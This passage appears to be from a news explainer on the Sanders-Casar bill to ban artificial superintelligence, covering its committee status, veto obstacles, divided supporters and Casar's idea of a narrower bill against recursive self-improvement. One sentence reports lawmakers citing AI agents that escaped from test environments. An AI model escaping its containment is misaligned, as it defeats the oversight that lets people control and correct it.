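Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill are still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, which improves the chances of a hearing. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House backer of the bill, wants a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

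Passing them would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that got through. Overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, so such a pause would need many Republicans to vote for it or the president to change his mind before his term ends in January 2029. Supporters of stricter rules are also divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

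Oversight without a pause draws more bipartisan interest. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped from test environments.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI, and said that it might attract Republican support. It would avoid the fight over creating a department, but it would need a clear definition of recursive self-improvement. The September bill uses the term only once and does not define it, as Reason notes. AI already does a good deal of the research at leading laboratories, so the drafters would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. Casar said the halt would last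 until there is better control of the situation. Without a department, the drafters would also have to specify who decides when that has happened.
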